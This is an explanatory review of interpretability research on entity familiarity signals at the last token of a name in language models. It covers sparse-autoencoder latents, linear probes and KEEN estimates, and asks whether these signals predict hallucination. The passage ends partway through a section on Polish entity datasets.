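# Entity familiarity signals at the last token of a name, and whether they predict hallucination

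## How a language model reads a name

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Its ability to recall facts about people, films and cities depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no model has facts about every name a user might type. Entity familiarity signals are patterns in a model's internal activity that differ between names it can recall facts about and names it cannot. Researchers measure them at the last fragment of a name, before the model starts its answer. The signals might help explain why models invent facts and help predict when they will.

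Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?* Their examples include the questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" LeBron James, a basketball star, is a known entity, meaning that Gemma gets facts about him right. Wilson Brown is a fabricated entity, a player who does not exist. A third category, unknown entities, covers real people or things whose attributes the model gets wrong. The two questions differ only in the name, so any difference in how the model handles them must start at the name.

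### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The table has one row per token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 rows in the models that Geva and colleagues studied, but no row for Pietro Mennea or LeBron James. The row for "James" is also used for Henry James and James Bond, so the model must combine information from several tokens to identify the person.

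It does this in a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B. At every token position, each layer adds two terms to the current vector x:

x ← x + a + m

The term a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that earlier layers write to by addition and later layers read from. The residual stream's values during a particular run are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

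Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the tokens, averages their vectors using those weights, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at that position. MLPs process each position separately, so information from "Wilson" can reach "Brown" only through attention.

Attention in the models discussed here is also causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this with a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. At "Wilson", the model has only "When was the player Wilson" to work with, and the text could still continue with Wilson Chandler, who did play in the NBA. The whole name is first available at "Brown", the final entity token, which is where most of the studies look for a familiarity signal.

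Because of the mask, no activation at "Brown" can depend on "born", which comes later. A signal at "Brown" may reflect whether the model has facts about the person, but it can't specifically indicate whether the model knows the birth date. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) gives two prompts about the same film. The final entity token can draw on the request in "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", where the request comes before the title, but not in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", where it comes after. Only the final prompt token, the last token before the model starts to answer, can always draw on the whole question, so results from that position don't necessarily apply to the final entity token.

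### From a name to a fact

The standard account of factual recall, from 2022 and 2023, has three steps. Early layers combine information from the name's tokens at its last token, MLPs add attributes of the entity there, and attention heads in later layers carry the requested attribute to the final prompt token.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that the final entity token is important when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors of the name. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single activation from the clean run, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this recovered. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered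 the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the final entity token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from MLPs. Restoring their output at this position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva and colleagues traced this information further through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 1,209 queries) and GPT-J (6 billion, 1,199 queries). They translated the vector at the final entity token into its 50 closest vocabulary items and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. When they blocked the final prompt token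 from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer dropped by up to 60 percent. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries, an attention update to the final prompt token already had the eventual answer as its top candidate.

The first step is clearest in *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), which asked Pythia 2.8B which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. For two-token names, the first two attention layers copied the first name onto the surname, and the next several MLP layers turned the pair into a vector from which the sport was easy to read. GPT-J may do something similar. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that its earliest attention layers have a strong effect at the final entity token, and says this probably reflects the model recognising the name as a unit.

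This account is a good outline, but it is incomplete. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models recall a fact by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms, each of which contributes to the correct attribute. Nanda and colleagues tried to explain how individual MLP neurons perform the lookup and concluded that they had fallen short. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (November 2025) still called the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. The tracing method also calls for caution, because Geva and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) for the finding that researchers can change a stored fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing identifies.

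The account has a larger gap for Wilson Brown, where the model has no fact to find. Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly, so their three steps don't establish what the same mechanism does in this case.

### Hallucination, confabulation and abstention

A model asked about Wilson Brown can answer that it has no information, or it can make up a date, which would be a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use that word for plausible falsehoods that a model states with too much confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

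Hallucination covers several kinds of failure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with what is true of the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions in the prompt. It also notes that wrong answers are not always random guesses, because models repeat popular misconceptions. Confabulation is narrower and means a fluent, invented answer about something the model does not know, such as a birth date for Wilson Brown when the model has no information about him. A wrong birth date for LeBron James could instead be a slip about someone very familiar to the model, and there is no obvious reason a signal of unfamiliarity would catch it.

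*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for any refusal to provide an answer. Here the word covers only cases where the model expresses uncertainty, says that it cannot answer, declines, or objects that the person or the premise is not real. Ferrando and colleagues call this knowledge refusal, and it is close to what Che and Li call knowledge abstention. It does not include refusing to help with something harmful, even when the wording is similar.

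Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect confabulation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could train it to abstain, but most benchmarks reward guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* nonetheless rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To abstain selectively, the model needs some internal quantity that differs between names it has learned about and unfamiliar ones.

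### Probes, directions and steering

One way to look for such a quantity is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers collect the vector x at the final entity token for many names, label each name as known or unknown, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w·x + b)

comes close to 1 for unknown names and to 0 for known ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe that works on names outside its training set shows that the activations contain the information. Whether later layers make any use of it is a separate matter.

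A cruder method needs no fitting. It averages the vectors of each group and subtracts:

d = (mean x over unknown names) − (mean x over known names)

Subtracting the mean activation for known names from the mean for unknown names gives the known-unknown direction, d. Some studies subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, with a mean of (2, 5) for known names and (6, 4) for unknown ones. Then d = (4, −1). A new name at x = (5, 4) scores d·x = 16, much closer to the unknown average of 20 than to the known average of 3. The direction includes every average difference between the groups, even those unrelated to knowledge.

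A direction can also serve to change the model. Steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

x ← x + αd

The number α sets the strength. If adding d makes the model abstain on LeBron James, the direction can control abstention. However, the formula doesn't limit α, and a large value can push activations well outside the range they take on ordinary inputs.

To grade a signal as a predictor, researchers mostly use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

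AUROC = P(score of a positive case > score of a negative case)

When wrong answers are the positives, AUROC is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a high value does not determine the score at which to act.

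### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes and mean differences, which need labels from the start, a sparse autoencoder can be used to search for meaningful directions without labels. Single coordinates of the residual stream are poor candidates because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream along with the matrices that read from and write to it would not change the model's behavior. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them.

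It has two halves. The encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list f, which consists mostly of zeros:

f = JumpReLU(Ex + b), where JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices E and D, the offsets b and c, and a separate threshold θ for each entry of f. It does so by making the following sum small over a very large number of activations:

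‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is the activation value of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of that column to the residual stream is a form of steering that amounts to increasing the latent's activation.

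Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) why the threshold helps. Suppose a latent's input is around 1.5 when its concept is absent and 5 when it is present. A plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative numbers, would output the 1.5 as a false positive. Subtracting 2 from every input would remove the false positive but also reduce the 5 to 3. A threshold of 2 sets the 1.5 to zero and leaves the 5 unchanged.

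Much of the work on familiarity uses *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The smallest ones for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,400 latents each. Lieberum and colleagues used the word "latent" to distinguish what an autoencoder learns from the features that the model itself may use, since the two may differ. They also noted that the field had no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

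### Cause and prediction

Suppose one of these methods finds a strong signal of unfamiliarity at "Brown". Does that signal cause the model to abstain, and does the model confabulate when the signal is missing or too weak? Does the signal predict factual errors before the model starts its answer?

Whether the signal predicts mistakes and whether it affects the model's behaviour are separate questions. Obscure names could produce both a strong signal and many wrong answers without the signal contributing to the errors. The signal could also cause abstention but predict mistakes poorly, if most mistakes concern names the model knows well. Steering alone can't settle the causal question. Che and Li argue that strong enough steering may activate pathways the model does not ordinarily use, so a direction can control a behaviour that the model normally produces in some other way.

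## Finding latents that separate known from unknown names

Testing either claim requires a specific signal. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about thousands of names and sorted the names by whether the model recalled facts about them. They then checked which latents in the Gemma Scope autoencoders were active on one group but not the other, and found one latent for known names and one for unknown names. Later studies have tested both latents and looked for similar ones in other models.

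### Labelling names as known or unknown

The names come from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. The dataset has 34,734 entities of four types:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Movies | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
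| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, publication year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues turned these facts into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete them. They checked the completions with fuzzy string matching, which accepts answers close to the correct text. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute. Each sentence requests the attribute after the name, so a latent at the final entity token can match only the label of the entity as a whole. They then used 50 percent of the entities for the search, 10 percent for validation and 40 percent for testing.

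Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels contain errors, and they wanted only a reasonable split between known and unknown entities. The model may correctly guess some attributes of an unknown entity, or miss the tested attributes of an entity despite recalling many other facts about it.

Lucky guesses probably affect some entity types more than others. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing each attribute correctly. It would get at least two right for 2.8 percent of entities with three attributes, like the players, but for 11.4 percent of entities with six, like the movies. Real chances also vary a lot by attribute, since "drama" is a decent guess for a film's genre but a birth date is almost impossible to guess.

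Cities have the opposite problem. Three of their four attributes are numerical, and a model could know a lot about a town's history without recalling its elevation. A town is dropped from the dataset if the model gets only its country right, and counts as unknown if the model gets all four attributes wrong, even if the model could have recalled other facts about it.

A single label also hides differences between facts about the same entity. The rule that Ferrando and colleagues used labels a film as known even if the model gets two attributes right and four wrong. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset of football players, movies, cities and songs, but labelled each fact separately. They counted a fact as known if most of the tokens in the correct answer were among the model's 500 most likely predictions. Even by this generous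 test, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute and missed at least one other for 1,865 of 3,669 entities.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which is about making models forget selected knowledge, uses the same procedure but takes fabricated names, such as Jaime Vasquez, as its unknown entities. The unknown entities from Wikidata are real, so latents labeled "unknown" in the two searches could respond to different things.

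### Scoring every latent

For each name in the training set, Ferrando and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the final entity token and passed it through the autoencoder for each layer. A latent fires if its activation value is above zero. For latent j in layer l, they computed how often it fires on each group:

f_known(l, j) = (known prompts on which the latent fires) / (all known prompts)

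f_unknown(l, j) = (unknown prompts on which the latent fires) / (all unknown prompts)

The separation score is the difference between the two:

s_unknown(l, j) = f_unknown(l, j) − f_known(l, j)

s_known(l, j) = f_known(l, j) − f_unknown(l, j)

An s_unknown of 1 means the latent fires on every unknown name and no known ones. A score of 0 means it fires equally often on both. The score depends only on how often the latent fires, so an activation barely above the threshold counts as much as a very strong one.

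A latent could get a high score on players for reasons that have nothing to do with songs or cities. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues computed a separate score for each entity type t, took the lowest of the four, and chose the latent for which this minimum was highest:

unknown-entity latent = argmax over (l, j) of [ min over t of s_unknown(l, j, t) ]

They chose the known-entity latent in the same way, using s_known. They also excluded any latent that fires on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, to limit the search to latents that are reasonably specific to names.

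As a made-up example, suppose latent A fires on 90 percent of unknown players and 5 percent of known players. Its separation score for players is then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The table gives the scores for A and two other imaginary latents.

| Latent (illustrative) | Players | Movies | Songs | Cities | Mean | Minimum | Firing rate on random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
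| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 6% |

Latent C has the best minimum, but the filter removes it because it fires on too much ordinary text. A has a higher mean than B and is far better on players, but it hardly separates known from unknown cities, so the max-min rule selects B. B is a sensible choice as a general signal of unfamiliarity, but it is not the best available detector of unknown players or unknown movies.

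The search also covers more than 400,000 candidates, with about 16,400 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, so chance may slightly inflate the top latent's score. The effect should be small with thousands of names of each type, but a fair estimate of how well the latent works still requires names that weren't used to choose it.

### What the search found

In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents follow a similar pattern for all four entity types: they rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The max-min score also increases towards the middle layers, so the most general latents are there too. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that latents in the early layers are more specialised and of lower quality, and that general ones emerge later. This fits the standard account of recall, in which the early layers first combine the tokens of a name.

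The two selected latents come from layers slightly after the peak. The known-entity latent is L13/7957, meaning latent 7957 at layer 13, and the unknown-entity latent is L15/11898. Che and Li point out that this layer numbering differs from that of the Gemma Scope release. The layer 15 site is the residual stream entering layer 15, which the release lists as the output of layer 14.

Ferrando and colleagues use pairs of prompts to illustrate what the latents respond to. L13/7957 fires on Michael Jordan, and L15/11898 fires on the misspelling Michael Joordan. L13/7957 also fires on the movie *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while L15/11898 fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Changing one letter or one word can be enough to switch from one latent to the other, but these are chosen examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

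The latents also seem to work on kinds of names that weren't used to select them. Ferrando and colleagues had a language model write 20 sentences about famous things, including the Mona Lisa, Walmart and the Andes, and another 20 that mostly contain invented fantasy names, such as King Zephyrion and the Zanthar civilization. Based on the latents' activations on these sentences, they concluded that the latents are highly general. The test suggests that the latents generalize, but 40 sentences are too few to measure how well.

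A better test used 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which the paper gives as August 2024. The models should have no facts about these songs, so the songs can be labeled unknown without a quiz. Ferrando and colleagues also repeated the whole search in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with its own set of public autoencoders, called Llama Scope. The most general latents were again in the middle layers in both models. The table shows how often the top latents of each model fire on the new songs and on ordinary tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text.

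| Model | Known latent, new songs | Unknown latent, new songs | Known latent, web text | Unknown latent, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The unknown latent fires more often than the known latent in all three models, as Ferrando and colleagues predicted. In Gemma 2 2B it fires about a hundred times as often on these songs as on web text. Lucky guesses and untested facts can't explain the result, because the labels come from release dates.

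However, the unknown latent does not fire on 47 percent of the songs in Gemma 2 2B and 45 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these misses may be legitimate, because a new song often has the same title as an older one and, as Ferrando and colleagues note, some titles may overlap with the pretraining data. The test also compares two latents on the same songs, rather than new songs with old ones, and the two latents have different thresholds. Llama's 76 percent looks best, but its unknown latent also fires on 2.6 percent of web tokens, about five times the rate in Gemma 2 2B. That rate would have failed the 2 percent filter, although the filter used the Pile rather than this web text.

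### Why a selective latent can be a moderate classifier

Ferrando and colleagues write that some latents fire "almost exclusively" on one class of names, but Che and Li measured more modest performance than this suggests. They tested both latents in Gemma 2 2B-IT, the version of the model trained to follow instructions, using 800 entities from the original test set. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known latent (L13/7957) and 0.745 for the unknown latent (L15/11898). The second figure means that the unknown latent's activation is higher on a random unknown name than on a random known one about three times in four.

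The two descriptions are compatible. A latent can fire "almost exclusively" on one class of names and still miss many names in that class. For example, if a latent fires on 50 of 100 unknown names and 2 of 100 known names, 96 percent of the names it fires on are unknown. But 50 of the 148 names it does not fire on are also unknown.

If a latent is only ever on or off, its AUROC follows directly from its firing rates. A random unknown name beats a random known name if the latent fires on the first and not on the second, and the pair counts as half a win if it fires on both or neither:

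AUROC = f_unknown(1 − f_known) + ½[f_unknown f_known + (1 − f_unknown)(1 − f_known)] = ½ + ½(f_unknown − f_known)

The difference in brackets is the separation score. With rates of 0.50 and 0.02, the AUROC is only 0.74, even though the latent is right almost every time it fires. An AUROC above 0.9 would require a separation score above 0.8. Real latents also vary in strength when they fire, which can raise or lower the AUROC.

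Che and Li recorded the score of L15/11898 at the final entity token for 400 questions about unknown entities. The score is the encoder's output before the JumpReLU threshold is applied, so it can be negative. The median was 4.80, a quarter of the scores were below 1.50, and the full range was −8.0 to 31.7. The latent therefore responds strongly to some unknown names and not at all to others, even though all 400 have the same label.

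Che and Li also matched 148 known entities with unknown ones and compared the latents' average values. L15/11898 was 4.59 units higher on the unknown entities, or 0.93 standard deviations. The gap for L13/7957 was 7.98 units in the other direction, or 1.62 standard deviations. To see what gaps of this size imply, suppose that the values in each group follow a bell curve of the same width and that the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

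AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Putting in 0.93 gives 0.745, and 1.62 gives 0.874, the same as the measured figures. The exact match may be partly luck, since the two measurements use different sets of entities and latent values need not follow bell curves. But gaps of around one standard deviation leave a lot of overlap, and an AUROC well short of 1.0 is what one should expect from them.

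Errors in the labels probably lower both figures. If the model guessed two attributes correctly, a latent that classifies the name as unfamiliar is marked wrong. The max-min rule also gives up some accuracy on individual entity types to get a latent that works on all four.

On these 800 entities, low activation of the known latent, L13/7957, is better evidence that a name is unknown than high activation of L15/11898. This is a little surprising, since L15/11898 has received more attention as the signal of unfamiliarity.

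### Dependence on the autoencoder

Both latents come from a particular set of autoencoders, and training another set might produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired up the latents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

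Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in just one autoencoder. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared 30 percent. Many of the latents without a counterpart had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear with another seed.

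Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. In the Gemma 2 2B layer results, similar latents in neighbouring layers could partly reflect this shared seed, so they may not be fully independent discoveries of the same signal.

There are some reasons to expect familiarity latents to be more reproducible than average. The 30 and 42 percent figures are for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with some other designs, and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU rather than TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared these two designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each autoencoder. They called a latent stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 percent of the other training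 runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. At similar sparsity, 62 percent of JumpReLU latents were stable and 3 percent were unstable, compared with 52 and 10 percent for TopK.

In their main TopK experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents more often responded to surface features of the text, such as substrings, capital letters and punctuation. Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings. A latent that responds to players, films, songs and cities looks more like the stable kind. However, the experiments measured whole dictionaries and did not track L13/7957 or L15/11898, so this comparison rests only on resemblance.

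The amount of training data also affects which latents appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the two familiarity latents. They compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one TopK variant, only 2 percent of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, rising to 29 percent after 50 million. Yet the small runs reconstructed activations nearly as well and did about as well at sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a given concept. A different autoencoder might therefore lack L15/11898 but contain another latent that detects unfamiliar names equally well.

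When a latent fails to reappear in another run, the information it carried may still be present. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lie in similar subspaces, so together they cover much the same directions. The autoencoders divide that space differently. If familiarity occupies several dimensions of the residual stream, one autoencoder might represent it with two latents and another with five, none of them closely matching the originals.

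Searches with other data and tools have found different latents. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 questions about fabricated entities with 50 about real ones in Gemma 2 2B-IT. It reports a Gemma Scope latent, number 15356 at layer 22, that fired on 88 percent of the fabricated entities and none of the real ones. Treated as an on/off detector, this latent would have an AUROC of 0.94. That doesn't show that it is a better latent than L15/11898, because names like Norlandia are easier to tell from real places than an obscure town is from a famous one. The result does show that the choice of names and layer affects which latent a search selects, even within the same collection of autoencoders.

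A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but are trained to imitate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing an activation. It reports 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the fabricated names. They were concentrated in layers 4 to 10, somewhat earlier than L13/7957 and L15/11898. With only three known names, many of these features could respond to famous men rather than to familiarity.

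Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports the most informative search in a newer model. It looked for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B, which is over ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B, comes from a different developer, and was trained in step-by-step reasoning. The search used a new TopK autoencoder. The signal was again strongest in the middle layers, and the best single latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814 (95 percent confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898).

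Vicentino also tried two methods that need no autoencoder. A linear probe at layer 32 reached 0.887, with an interval of 0.823 to 0.941, and a difference of means reached 0.859. The latent is easier to interpret, but its interval overlaps the probe's, and the abstract describes it as statistically indistinguishable from both alternatives. Both methods work directly on the model's activations, so the separation in Qwen3.6-27B can't be a product of the particular autoencoder.

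## Whether the signal tracks knowledge, fame, existence or spelling

A signal can separate known names from unknown ones without measuring knowledge. The names a model recalls facts about are mostly famous, usually belong to things that exist, and tend to have familiar spellings, so a signal that responded to any one of these properties would also separate the two groups well. To find out whether a signal tracks knowledge, fame, existence or spelling, researchers need names that have some of these properties but not others.

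| Name | Model recalls facts | Famous | Exists | Familiar spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A star athlete whose career a small model gets wrong | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sherlock Holmes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A lower-league player | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wilson Brown | no | no | no | yes |
| King Zephyrion | no | no | no | no |

LeBron James and King Zephyrion differ in every column, so a signal that separates them could reflect any of the four properties. A lower-league player and Wilson Brown differ only in whether they exist. If a signal has the same value for both, it probably doesn't measure existence.

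Fame and existence can affect a model's activations only through the training data, mainly through how often a name appears there. A model also learns facts through this exposure, so knowledge and fame are especially hard to separate.

### Knowledge: the KEEN probes

One way to test whether the signal tracks knowledge is to measure what the model knows and check whether activations predict it. Gottesman and Geva (2024) did this in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, using probes called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities). KEEN predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model will answer correctly, rather than sorting names into known and unknown.

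To build this target, Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset. They turned Wikidata facts about them into questions, using handwritten templates for 42 relations such as birthplace, director and record label. The average entity had 5.3 questions. For an entity s, the target is

y(s) = (questions about s that the model answers correctly) / (all questions about s)

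A question counted as correctly answered if the model's response to at least one wording of it contained any accepted form of the right answer. Pythia 12B, for example, scored 0.67 on 12 questions about George Washington.

The probe's input comes from a separate run in which the model reads only "This document describes" and the name. Gottesman and Geva recorded the residual stream at the final entity token in three consecutive layers, centered three-quarters of the way through the model. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25. They rescaled each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 across entities, then averaged the three vectors into a single vector z. The probe is

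f(z) = σ(θ·z)

with σ as before. They chose the weights θ to minimize the squared difference between f(z) and y(s) on 65 percent of the entities, and tested the probe on another 20 percent.

They also trained probes to predict the factuality of longer text, measured as the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. For this they used FActScore, a dataset of model-written biographies broken into individual claims, each checked against Wikipedia.

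The table gives the correlation between each predictor's scores and each of the two targets. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The question-answering results cover GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models, two LLaMA2 models and Vicuna 13B.

| Predictor | Question-answering accuracy, six models | Factuality of biographies, Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| KEEN on the residual stream | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.66 |
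| KEEN on vocabulary scores | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.66 |
| KEEN on 50 vocabulary scores | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Output of the last attention layer | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Output of the last MLP | 0.49 to 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.37 |

For Pythia 12B, the correlation between KEEN and the factuality of biographies reached 0.77. A probe trained only on question-answering accuracy also predicted factuality, with a correlation of about 0.6, so KEEN is not specific to one style of question. The models also hedged more often on entities with lower KEEN scores.

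These are good results for a method that uses only a name. Squaring the correlations shows that KEEN accounts for roughly a third to slightly under half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Some of the remaining variation comes from which questions were asked. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about someone, its score on five of them would often be 0.4 or 0.6, and sometimes 0.2 or 0.8. Even a perfect measure of knowledge would therefore have a correlation below 1 with these scores.

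The comparison with pageviews is weaker evidence than it seems that KEEN measures more than fame, because the table probably overstates KEEN's advantage. A few entities get far more views than the rest, so the raw count is a poor linear predictor of a number between 0 and 1. When Gottesman and Geva also tried a thresholded logarithm of pageviews, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better in every case.

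The attention and MLP baselines use the same token as KEEN but take the output of a single component in the last layer, while KEEN uses the whole residual stream from somewhat earlier layers. The difference in layers doesn't seem to explain KEEN's advantage. When Gottesman and Geva trained KEEN on the last three layers of Pythia 12B and LLaMA2 7B, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.63, about the same as with the usual layers. The advantage more likely comes from using everything that earlier components have added to the stream.

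The vocabulary variant makes the probe easier to interpret. It multiplies the vectors by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, giving one score for each of the 30,000 to 50,000 vocabulary items. The probe then learns a weight for each item. Keeping only the 50 most influential items makes the probe somewhat less accurate but leaves a list that a person can read. For Pythia 12B, items that raised the predicted accuracy included "Senator", "Players" and "nationality", while items that lowered it included fragments such as "lys", "jo" and "dep". Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vectors of poorly known entities contain less information and so promote less meaningful tokens.

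The list also suggests another explanation for some of KEEN's success. Entities with high scores for "Senator", such as Rand Paul, had accuracies of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with an average of 0.35. If Pythia does better on politicians than on most other subjects, a probe can improve its predictions by detecting that someone is a politician, even if it doesn't detect how much the model knows about that person. Computing correlations separately for politicians, films and football clubs would show how much of KEEN's success this explains.

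### Fame: Polish names from obscure to famous

Some signals are strong even when a model's knowledge is poor. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous Polish names with invented ones in Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every size. Yet under strict grading, the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. A more lenient rubric raised these counts to 6 and 33.

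The AUROC was too close to 1 to show whether familiarity comes in degrees, so Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, built a dataset that runs from obscure to famous. It contains 1,200 real Polish entities, with 300 each of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group is split into deciles of 30 by pageviews on Polish Wikipedia over 12 months. Another 60 fabricated names per group, 240 in total, serve as a baseline.

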